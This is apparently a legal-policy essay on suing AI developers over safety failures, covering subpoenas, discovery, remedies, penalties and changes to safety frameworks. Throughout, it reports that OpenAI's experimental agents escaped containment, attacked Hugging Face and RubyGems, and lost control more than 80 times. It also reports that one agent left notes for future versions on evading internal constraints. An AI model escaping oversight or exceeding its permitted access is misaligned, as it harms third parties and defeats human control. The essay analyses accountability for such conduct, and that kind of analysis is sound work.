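In Saúl Luciano Lliuya's flood case against RWE, his lawyers could estimate the company's share of the world's industrial emissions without internal documents, because researchers had calculated it from published data. Governments also require many power stations and factories to report their emissions. Climate plaintiffs who allege deception have needed internal documents, and many rely on memos in which ExxonMobil's scientists discussed global warming decades ago. Journalists published some of those memos in 2015.

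Plaintiffs in AI cases nearly always need internal records. An outsider can't tell from using a model whether the developer finished its promised month of testing, who read the results, or whether anyone was monitoring the agents on a particular night. The nonprofits have had to base the opening of their complaint on news stories, interviews and the companies' publications.

A company attacked by a developer's AI agents may have its own evidence of what happened. Hugging Face published a technical timeline of the July intrusion and counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents. Such records can prove what the agents did, but not which safeguards OpenAI had switched off or what its staff knew.

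### The attorneys general's letter of August 2026

On August 3, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, the Iowa Attorney General and 14 counterparts, including those of Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to Sam Altman. They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records and to stop the type of hacking test that had led to the attack until it showed it could run such tests responsibly. They also demanded that it protect employees who reported wrongdoing.

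The categories cover how OpenAI discovered the attack, earlier break-ins by its models, its procedures for safe testing, and any recommendations for more safeguards or human monitoring. One category covers notes that an agent reportedly left for future versions of itself, explaining how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. The attorneys general warned that failing to keep these materials could lead to "spoliation sanctions", the penalties a court can impose for destroying evidence. The warning is useful because companies routinely delete old logs, and without it OpenAI could more easily say that it had not expected a lawsuit.

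According to news reports cited in the letter, monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, and employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several evaluations running at once. If OpenAI's records confirm this, they would be strong evidence against any claim that it constantly oversaw its experiments.

### Subpoenas

A letter cannot force a company to hand anything over, but in most states an attorney general can issue a subpoena before filing a suit. Alabama's attorney general did so, according to his office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

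*Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) contains 16 requests. OpenAI must describe every safety measure it used in the tests and produce its records of other intrusions. It must also supply earlier versions of each document, including drafts, which could show whether it rewrote a policy after the attack. If it withholds or blacks out anything as legally privileged, it must explain why for each document. Alabama also asks for the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of model testing. This would help investigators find witnesses, but it requires the company to compile a list of its internal critics.

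California's investigation of OpenAI shows how a company can slow this process. California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena more than a month later, in September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In his complaint, he alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and that its redacted communications contained only "high-level descriptions of select security incidents". OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

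Bonta could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoena and waited for the answers. Instead, he sued first, which gave him a litigant's broader powers but meant he had to allege many facts "based on information and belief". This means he thinks they are true but can't yet prove them, and he will have to find that proof before trial.

Investigators also tend to ask about dangers they already know about. In June, a month before the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI about its advertising, its treatment of minors and older people, its handling of health data, and ChatGPT's tendency to flatter users, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The subpoenaed records may include little about how the company contains experimental models.

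Federal and European officials are now asking about such incidents. Bot Mutiny relays an Axios report that the FTC formally demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, and a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office has requested information from both. Rep. Casar's office asked OpenAI for a detailed timeline, including when the agent first tried to get around its security measures. A single representative can't compel an answer, though a committee can. Regulators usually keep what they collect confidential until they sue, so private plaintiffs may have to gather the same evidence again.

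### Discovery

Private plaintiffs get most of their evidence through discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant documents and answer questions under oath. In a California court, a plaintiff can demand documents ten days after serving the lawsuit. Defendants often ask the judge to postpone discovery until the court rules on whether the claims are legally sufficient.

A developer will object that its test methods and model designs are trade secrets. xAI has made a related argument against a California statute that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the company argues that forced publication takes its property without compensation. That argument is weaker in discovery, because a judge can order that only the other side's lawyers and experts see sensitive documents. Such an order protects the developer's secrets,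 but it may also keep the public from learning about a danger if the case settles.

Companies also send lawyers to investigate accidents, partly so that they can claim privilege over the findings, but courts sometimes reject the claim. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons even without the threat of lawsuits. An AI developer that routinely reviews its safety incidents would face the same argument.

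European courts give claimants less access to evidence. A Dutch claimant must normally identify the documents it wants rather than demand everything relevant, and the Representative Actions Directive lets a consumer body ask for the defendant's evidence only after producing what evidence it reasonably can itself. But a US statute allows a federal judge to order an American company to provide evidence for a foreign case. A Dutch foundation could therefore sue in The Hague and ask a judge in San Francisco to order OpenAI or Anthropic to hand over test records, although the judge may refuse.

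### Employees and outside evaluators

An employee can tell investigators which records exist. Bonta already quotes current and former OpenAI staff who warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control. But an employee who knows that a particular test never took place would help him far more.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the statute or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. An older California law protects nearly all employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, a Connecticut law signed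 in May 2026 added protections for people who report problems with frontier models.

SB 53 does not protect an employee who gives documents to a newspaper or to the nonprofits' lawyers. It therefore gives the attorney general more information but helps private plaintiffs much less, since they may have to question the employee under oath to learn what that person knows.

Outside evaluators such as METR can supply evidence without risking a job at the company. They usually test models under agreements that limit what they may publish, but a confidentiality agreement does not excuse an American organization from obeying a subpoena. But an evaluator that spent two weeks with one version of a model may not know whether the developer later weakened a filter. Evaluators also depend on developers for access, and one that often testified against them might not get it again.

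### Redacted reports

SB 53 requires developers to publish safety information but lets them redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The incident reports they send to the state are exempt from California's public records law, so campaigners cannot use that law to get copies.

A redacted report can still help a plaintiff, because the developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the full text for five years. If the developer discloses that outside testers examined a model's cyber abilities but redacts their results, a plaintiff knows the results exist and can ask a judge to order the developer to produce them.

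## What could a court order, and would it come in time?

A plaintiff who proves a case against an AI developer still needs a judge to order something useful. A judge's options range from declaring that the company broke the law to banning it from building new models, but each legal claim allows only some of them. A final judgment also tends to take years, while the leading developers release new models every few months.

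### The remedies and the claims that lead to them

| Remedy | Main legal routes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration that the defendant broke the law | Most civil claims, human rights law | Compels nothing by itself |
| Corrected statements | UCL, FTC Act, Lanham Act, European consumer law | The company can comply without becoming safer |
| Disclosure of safety information | SB 53 (through the UCL), EU AI Act | Developers can redact secrets |
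| Compliance with a named safeguard | SB 53 (through the UCL), Dutch standard of care, OpenAI's agreement with California | Needs a precise promise |
| Outside monitor | UCL, FTC settlements | Few outsiders have the skills |
| Abatement | Public nuisance | Hard to define what the company must remove |
| Civil penalties | SB 53, UCL, Florida's consumer law | Only public officials can seek them |
| Repayment of profits | UCL, Lanham Act | Hard to trace profits to the violation |
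| Damages | Negligence, securities law | Available only after a loss |
| Halt to development | Public nuisance, UCL, Dutch standard of care | No court has yet ordered one |

Later plaintiffs can cite a declaration, but it leaves the defendant free to carry on. Florida is seeking a declaration against OpenAI, along with orders and money, according to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*. The European Court of Human Rights relies heavily on declarations. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* it found that Switzerland had violated the Convention, awarded the association €80,000 for its costs, and left the government to choose what to do next.

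Judges are used to ordering companies to correct false statements, but even these corrections can take years to appear. The US government sued the major tobacco companies in 1999 for misleading the public about smoking, and in 2006 a federal judge ordered them to publish corrections. The companies contested the wording, partly on free-speech grounds, and the corrections did not appear until November 2017.

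An order to follow a named safeguard would protect people more directly. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could seek one under OpenAI's restructuring agreement. Other developers have no such agreement, so a plaintiff would have to sue under the UCL over a violation of SB 53 or, in the Netherlands, rely on the unwritten standard of care.

A judge can also appoint an outsider to check that a company is complying. In 2013, after finding that Apple had conspired to raise e-book prices, a federal judge appointed a former Justice Department official to monitor its antitrust compliance for two years. The FTC usually obtains outside checks through settlements. Zoom, for example, agreed to have an independent assessor review its security every two years. Someone monitoring an AI developer would need access to unreleased models and would have to hire engineers, most of whom would probably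 have worked for a developer.

California's suit against OpenAI asks for abatement as well. In the state's lead paint case, a trial judge in 2014 ordered three companies to put $1.15 billion into a fund to make homes safe. An appeals court limited the order to houses built before 1951, and the companies eventually settled for much less. Lead paint stays on a wall until somebody removes it, but the attack on Hugging Face ended after two and a half days, so Bonta will have to argue that the nuisance is OpenAI's continuing way of testing models. Abatement would then mean changing how OpenAI tests them, and perhaps creating a fund for organizations whose systems the agents damaged.

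Bonta also wants OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations. Under the UCL, private plaintiffs can recover only money in which they have an ownership interest, but a statute in force since 2024 lets the attorney general demand profits even if no identifiable customer lost that money. The state would have to work out how much OpenAI earned by testing models unsafely, which would be difficult because experiments bring in no revenue of their own and the company still loses money.

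The FTC has sometimes gone further and made companies destroy what they built. In 2021 Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, settled charges that it had misled users about facial recognition, and it had to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with their photos. A frontier developer that had to delete a model would lose an enormous investment. But Everalbum's models were a direct product of its violation, and it would be much harder to show that a language model exists only because its developer skipped a safety test.

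Damages compensate for past harm, but a plaintiff can also seek an order about the defendant's future conduct. The woman suing in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* wants punitive damages and an injunction to stop OpenAI from providing therapy through ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud. A plaintiff could use a safety framework to help prove malice by showing that the company had described the danger in writing and then knowingly ignored it.

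### How large could the penalties be?

The size of a civil penalty depends mostly on what the judge counts as a violation. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and the UCL allows up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. California has sued two OpenAI entities, so it could collect up to $5,000 per violation under the UCL.

The table below applies these limits to figures in the state's complaint, as Headwaters Wire summarized them. The complaint describes more than 80 losses of control, about 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, and about 17,600 hostile actions. The table assumes that every item counted was a violation, which no court has found. The figure of one million readers is invented.

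| Law | What the judge counts | Number | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | One failure to follow the framework | 1 | $1 million |
| SB 53 | Each loss of control | 80 | $80 million |
| UCL | Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| UCL | Each attacking agent | 700 | $3.5 million |
| UCL | Each hostile action | 17,600 | $88 million |
| UCL | Each Californian who read a misleading assurance | 1 million | $5 billion |
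| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover | $50 billion | $1.5 billion |

The maximum European fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table uses OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of November 2026, which The Wall Street Journal reported as about $50 billion. The actual ceiling would be lower for now, because the Act uses turnover in the preceding financial year and OpenAI has been growing. It would still be far larger than a single SB 53 penalty, which equals about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

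California judges have accepted very high violation counts in deception cases. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and a related advertising law. The trial judge had counted about 275,000 violations, such as misleading brochures, and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each. The appeals court removed the penalties for spoken statements, leaving about 240,000 violations. If a court counted violations this way, a developer could owe far more in penalties for a false assurance on a popular website than for the dangerous experiment it concealed.

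A judge does not have to impose the maximum penalty. Under the UCL, judges consider how serious, persistent and deliberate the misconduct was and how much the defendant can afford, and the US Constitution forbids excessive fines. A $5 billion penalty for one sentence is therefore unlikely, but the threat of it gives the state a good reason to emphasize OpenAI's statements and to find out how many people read them.

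Florida's consumer law allows higher penalties than the UCL. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land reports. If a judge counted each of 20,000 users under 13 as a separate willful violation, the maximum penalty would be $200 million.

### Orders have to be specific

A company that disobeys an injunction can be fined for contempt of court, so the order must make clear what the company has to do. In 2016 the FTC ordered LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed patients' data, to establish a reasonable security program. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2018 because it did not tell LabMD to do or stop doing anything specific. To enforce it, a judge would have had to decide what reasonable security meant while considering whether to punish the company for lacking it.

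An order to develop AI safely would have the same defect. A judge could more easily order OpenAI to keep experimental agents off the internet, or to have a qualified person watching whenever it tests their hacking abilities. But these orders would address only known dangers, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face used a flaw OpenAI had not known about.

English judges are also reluctant to supervise an ongoing activity. In 1997 the House of Lords refused to make the supermarket chain Safeway reopen a loss-making store, although its lease required it to keep trading. Lord Hoffmann worried that the parties would keep returning to court to argue about whether the company was obeying the order. He thought it easier to order a defendant to achieve a result, because a judge can inspect the finished work. By that reasoning, an order to complete a month of outside testing before release is easier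 to justify than an order to monitor models carefully for years.

Even if an order is clear, a judge may think the decision belongs to elected politicians, as the majority did in *Juliana*. Legislators can also block a claim by changing the law. Setzer and Higham report that New Zealand's government plans legislation to shield companies from climate liability, which could defeat Mike Smith's claim against Fonterra and the other companies. In the US Congress, the Stop the Climate Shakedowns Act would end pending climate suits against companies. If a court came close to stopping AI development, the developers would no doubt ask for similar protection.

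### Free speech

The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so a court can order a developer to stop making a false claim about its product. Orders to publish information are easier to challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. It reasoned that the state was forcing them to express opinions on controversial subjects. A developer has a weaker objection to reporting whether it ran a particular test, because that is a plain fact.

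xAI also argues that California's law on training-data summaries violates its free-speech rights, according to The American Bazaar. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The judge criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The ruling is preliminary, but it suggests that developers will need concrete evidence of harm to defeat disclosure requirements.

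A ban on publishing model weights would raise the most difficult free-speech question. American courts have accepted that computer code can be speech. But in 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped a hackers' magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. A court could apply the same reasoning to weights that let anyone run a dangerous model. An order against training a model should be easier to defend, since training by itself communicates nothing to the public.

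American judges are especially suspicious of orders that prevent publication in advance. In March 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. That September a newspaper published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. An order barring one developer from releasing its model's weights would likewise become pointless if another developer released an equally capable model.

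### National security

The federal government can try to influence private lawsuits too. On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department filed a statement in the copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York. It urged the court to reject the argument that training language models on copyrighted texts is unlawful, and said that limits on training threaten national security, according to Revera's *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case*. The department can file similar statements in state courts, so a California judge considering a freeze could well receive one, but would not have to agree with it.

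But American courts give such concerns considerable weight. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off California. Environmental groups feared for whales and other marine mammals, but the justices thought the lower courts had undervalued the Navy's need for realistic training. A developer that supplies the military could make a similar argument against a halt. It would have trouble using that argument against an order to protect its model weights, because a foreign government could use stolen weights against the United States.

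### Years for a judgment, months for a model

The three best-known European climate cases have all been slow.

| Case | Started | First court ruling | Final judgment | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Urgenda* | November 2013 | June 2015 | December 2019 | 6 years 1 month |
| *KlimaSeniorinnen* | November 2016 (Switzerland), November 2020 (Strasbourg) | November 2018 | April 2024 | 7 years 4 months |
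| *Milieudefensie v. Shell* | April 2019 | May 2021 | Expected in 2027 | About 8 years |

AI changes much faster than this. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and had reached GPT-6.2 by November. METR measures progress by the length of software task a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In November 2026 it found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Nobody can safely project that rate over the six years *Urgenda* took, but even a judgment two years from now would probably concern models no longer in use.

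Procedural disputes alone can take months. Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, and OpenAI had the case moved to federal court. In July the state called OpenAI's arguments for the move "frivolous" and an attempt at delay (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026). A federal judge sent the case back in September (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). By then, more than three months had passed, almost one of METR's doubling periods, without a ruling on OpenAI's conduct.

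American cases vary widely in length. Elon Musk's federal suit against OpenAI took about 21 months from complaint to verdict. California's lead paint litigation began in 2000 and ended with a settlement in 2019. California now normally requires plaintiffs to bring a civil case to trial within five years, but appeals can add several more years.

Delay matters less in climate cases because the problem changes more slowly. A ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2019 does the same damage as one emitted in 2013, so an old claim still fits the facts. In an AI case, the developer may have withdrawn the model and rewritten the framework before trial, and a judge may see no point in an order about either. Plaintiffs would do better to challenge a practice that is likely to outlast any one model, such as testing hacking agents without human supervision. Delay affects penalties and damages less because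 they concern what the company has already done.

### Interim injunctions

Before trial, a judge can also issue an interim injunction (called a preliminary or temporary injunction in the US) to keep a situation from getting worse while the case continues. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days. When a Mr. Brunell asked a Vermont court to stop software updates that he believed would destroy four "autonomous presences", the judge explained that injunctions are an extraordinary remedy. Vermont courts can issue a restraining order without hearing the other side only if specific facts clearly show "immediate and irreparable injury".

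Federal courts apply the test in *Winter*, under which the plaintiff must show four things:

- it is likely to win the case;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of hardships favors it;
- the order is in the public interest.

When deciding whether to grant an interim order, California judges weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. If a public official sues under a law that provides for injunctions, as the UCL does, and will probably win, the court presumes that the potential harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. Bonta could therefore get an interim order more easily than the four nonprofits.

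Private plaintiffs must also usually post a bond to cover what the defendant would lose if the injunction turned out to be wrong, whereas the state is exempt. For a freeze on five of the world's leading developers, those losses could run to billions of dollars. The nonprofits could ask the judge for a much smaller bond, but granting one would leave the companies with little protection against a mistake.

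#### What plaintiffs have obtained so far

Courts have acted quickly against OpenAI in narrow disputes. Jane Doe filed her complaint on April 9, 2026, and the court scheduled a hearing on an emergency order for April 13, according to *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026). She also asked for early access to evidence. Her lawyers could point to one user and one account, and the resulting order to keep the account locked placed almost no burden on OpenAI.

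In June 2025, a federal judge in a trademark case temporarily barred OpenAI from using the name "io" for its planned devices, after a company called IYO said the name was too close to its own. An appeals court upheld that order in December, and the judge replaced it with a preliminary injunction in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using ‘io’ Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026). Temporary orders can therefore last most of a year. But OpenAI could continue with the devices under another name, while a ban on new models would leave it no such option.

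Florida is asking for much more. In a motion filed on September 28, it asked a state judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT, according to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*. The state also wants to stop the chatbot from using first-person language and from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. As evidence of the danger, it cites attacks by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and on RubyGems, a service for sharing code.

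Florida argues that OpenAI has effectively endorsed the injunction, because its leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". The argument is clever but not very strong, because a company that supports rules for its whole industry has not agreed to stop alone. Some of the motion's demands are also stronger than others. A judge can readily order OpenAI not to misrepresent ChatGPT's safety. A ban on ChatGPT saying "I" is open to a free-speech objection, and "independent safety guardrails" may be too vague to enforce unless the state specifies who must approve what.

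The motion was still pending in mid-November, more than six weeks later, according to Claims Journal. Headwaters Wire reports that California's complaint says OpenAI announced its pause in training on September 25 and ended it on October 1. A judge therefore has less reason to treat the pause as a substitute for an order. American courts are also cautious about accepting that a voluntary stop makes a ruling unnecessary, because the defendant could resume once the case ended.

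#### Could an interim order arrive before the harm?

The plaintiff has to know about the danger in time. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new model when it releases the model, so outsiders may not learn until then that a test never took place. A judge could still order the company to withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but if the company had published the weights, nobody could recall the copies.

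Much of the danger also arises before release. No outsider could have asked for an order against OpenAI's July experiments, because nobody outside the company knew how it was running them. Now that OpenAI has acknowledged the attack and Bonta has alleged more than 80 losses of control, a plaintiff has the specific facts a judge wants, so an interim order on containment is realistic. An interim order to prevent a future catastrophe would be much harder to get, because the plaintiff would have to show that the catastrophe was likely and that a largely untested legal theory would probably succeed.

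Even if plaintiffs win an order, an appeal may delay it. In California, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that makes a defendant change the existing situation, but not one that only stops it from acting. If a court ordered OpenAI to install a new monitoring system, OpenAI could appeal and generally wait for the result before complying. An order not to release an unreleased model would normally stay in force during an appeal. Plaintiffs who need quick protection therefore have reason to word their request as a prohibition where they honestly can.

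Dutch courts can be faster. They offer summary proceedings for urgent cases, often with a decision within weeks, and can order a company to pay a penalty for each day it disobeys. A Dutch judge can also make an ordinary judgment enforceable immediately. The Hague District Court did this with its 2021 order against Shell, so Shell had to start complying while it appealed.

### Did the climate winners get what the courts ordered?

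The Netherlands narrowly achieved the 25% cut ordered in *Urgenda*, with 2020 emissions about 25.5% below the 1990 level, according to official figures. The government had closed a coal-fired power station near Amsterdam years earlier than planned to help meet the target. But the pandemic had also reduced traffic and industrial activity, and the winter was mild. In 2021 emissions rose again, to about 24% below the 1990 level. It is therefore hard to say how much of the 2020 cut the court order caused.

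Germany responded to *Neubauer* faster than the court had required. Within two months of the ruling's publication in April 2021, parliament raised the 2030 target for cutting emissions from 55% to 65% and moved the climate neutrality date from 2050 to 2045. An election was due that September and climate policy was popular, so many politicians already wanted to do what the judges were asking.

Swiss politicians were much less cooperative. In June 2024, two months after the *KlimaSeniorinnen* judgment, both chambers of parliament accused the Strasbourg court of judicial activism and declared that Switzerland was already doing enough. The government took a similar position in August, citing a revised climate law that parliament had passed shortly before the judgment. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which supervises compliance, can apply diplomatic pressure but cannot change Swiss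 law. In March 2025 it acknowledged progress but asked for more information, including on how Switzerland's targets fit within a carbon budget.

Shell weakened its plans while the 2021 order was still in force. In March 2024 it loosened its 2030 target for the carbon intensity of the energy it sells, from a 20% cut to a cut of between 15% and 20%, and dropped its 2035 target. Carbon intensity measures emissions per unit of energy, so the change did not by itself violate an order about total emissions. But it suggests that the order had not led the company to change direction.

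Setzer and Higham conclude, partly from case studies of South Korea and New York State, that turning a climate judgment into policy takes sustained political will and further legal work. Warren (2025), in *The Narrative Purpose of Climate Change Litigation*, goes further, arguing that results usually fall short of what campaigners asked for. In Warren's view, many cases are worth bringing mainly because they publicize the harm, shame a government or company, and gradually change legal norms. *Urgenda* gives this view some support, since it inspired a category of suits against governments. But slow changes in norms are a poor substitute for an order if the danger could arrive within a few years.

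Publicity can also cost a company money before any judgment. Misato Sato and colleagues at the London School of Economics studied 108 climate lawsuits filed against listed companies in the United States and Europe between 2005 and 2021. On average, a new suit or an unfavorable ruling left the defendant's share value 0.41% below its expected level. For the largest fossil-fuel and cement producers, the drop after an unfavorable ruling was about 1.5%.

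A 0.41% fall would cost the shareholders of a $1 trillion AI company $4.1 billion, more than almost every penalty calculated above. But AI investors may react differently. Six days after the nonprofits asked a judge to freeze Anthropic's main business, the company sold its shares for more than it had expected.

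## Would lawsuits lead to weaker promises?

A developer that fears a lawsuit over its safety framework can follow the framework more carefully or write a looser one, which is often easier. Suppose a framework contains 40 commitments that an outsider could check, and the company has a 1% chance of breaking each one in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that it breaks at least one that year is about 33%. A competitor that promises only to take "appropriate precautions" runs almost no such risk, even if its models are more dangerous. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, it relied on a clause that OpenAI could have left out.

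If developers respond this way, enforcement punishes those that promise most, and the public learns less about all of them. But a precise promise also benefits the company that makes it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies take much more interest in that practice. Lawsuits make precise promises riskier, but they also make them more valuable, because an enforceable promise should impress recruits and customers more than one that any competitor can copy and ignore.

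### How the frameworks changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect that February, introduced the current division between the company's own plans and its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. It says of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

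In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund were most concerned that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but they pointed out that the commitment had always been conditional. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the next version also let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic kept its existing protections and mainly weakened promises about future models, such as security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing their weights.

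Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still current in early December, retains two firm duties to delay development. Both apply only to models that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition is met. A plaintiff would have even less information, so a court could hardly ever find that Anthropic had broken these promises.

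Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because its tests could not show conclusively whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and a single company might be unable to achieve some of the promised safeguards. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, because it would then have to adopt very costly safeguards or pause.

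OpenAI made similar changes earlier. It had once said that it would not release a model presenting more than a "medium risk" (Fortune 2025). In April 2025, it revised its Preparedness Framework to let it release a High-capability model once safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. This change is smaller than it sounds, because the old risk rating also took safeguards into account. A bigger change is that OpenAI may now adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided the overall risk does not increase (The Decoder).

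OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the revision focused more sharply on the most important risks and set stronger requirements for minimizing them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early review, praised the new attention to misaligned models inside the company but found that the sections on safeguards didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. The reviewer concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

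Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, provided for holding back a model, or taking other precautions, if the model approached a dangerous capability before safeguards were ready. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of these protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, reasoning that safeguards protect society only if every relevant developer has them. The same version was firmer about releases, because it required a company governance body to approve a documented safety case before a model above a threshold could be released. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended these reviews to some large-scale uses of models inside the company and added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

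### Was it the lawyers?

All three companies made important duties depend on what their competitors do, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave competition as the reason. None of them publicly blamed the risk of lawsuits. That is weak evidence that lawsuits weren't the cause, since few companies would admit to weakening a safety policy on legal advice, but the timing also suggests they weren't. Google DeepMind and OpenAI introduced their clauses about competitors months before California enacted SB 53, and more than a year before Florida brought the first state-led suit against OpenAI. Support inside Anthropic for its rewrite also predated SB 53's enactment.

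Anthropic's new policy also requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its models, their safeguards and its reasons for continuing. A company trying mainly to avoid lawsuits would probably have disclosed less, because these reports contain many statements about the present, which are the easiest kind to challenge as misleading.

Anthropic has shown some signs of legal caution, however. It says that its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense rather than as SB 53 defines it. This helps keep the policy voluntary, as does having a separate document for the statute, though Anthropic may only have wanted to avoid confusion.

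Embarrassment can lead a developer to loosen a precise rule even without a lawsuit. After finding in 2024 that it had missed a few of its policy's requirements, including the three-month testing deadline, Anthropic decided that it "needed to incorporate more flexibility into our policies". Nobody had sued or threatened to, and legal liability would have given Anthropic another reason to add that flexibility.

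OpenAI's recent conduct suggests that lawsuits would not lead to weaker promises. On November 18, 2026, two days after California sued it over allegedly false assurances about its safeguards, the company published unusually specific ones. It said that it trains models in environments without internet access, that work stops automatically if monitoring detects a model reaching the internet, and that it can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). OpenAI had presumably prepared these assurances before the suit, so the suit probably did not cause them, but it also did not stop the company from publishing them.

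OpenAI is also rewriting its framework, most of which dates back to 2023. The company said in August that it was doing so because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds the document describes (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). It listed new internal rules at the same time, including one under which staff are expected to pause an activity if the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary and they cannot conclusively rule it out within 30 minutes. If the new framework contains a rule that precise, plaintiffs will be able to enforce more of it than of the old one. The fear that lawsuits weaken promises will be more plausible if the framework describes only a general approach to monitoring.

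A weaker promise does not always mean weaker precautions. In August OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run of that type on hold. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic said on November 30 it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. Amodei also committed the company to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. He described Anthropic's recent voluntary steps as ones "which we hope to formalize over time", so the public has to rely on the company's willingness to keep taking them.

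### Companies that went quiet about climate

The clearest evidence that legal risk can make companies say less comes from Canada. In June 2024 Parliament amended the Competition Act to require businesses to back up claims about the environmental benefits of their activities with an internationally recognized method. The Pathways Alliance, a group of the largest oil sands producers, removed the content of its website and blamed the uncertainty the law had created. In its November 2025 budget, the government proposed to withdraw parts of the law, saying the law had led some businesses to slow or reverse their environmental efforts.

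Silence was not necessarily a bad result. Greenpeace had complained in 2023 that the alliance's advertising was misleading, and such a law is supposed to get misleading claims removed. But a company afraid of an unfamiliar legal standard may also remove true claims, and nobody can tell from a blank website how many of the missing claims were true and how many were misleading.

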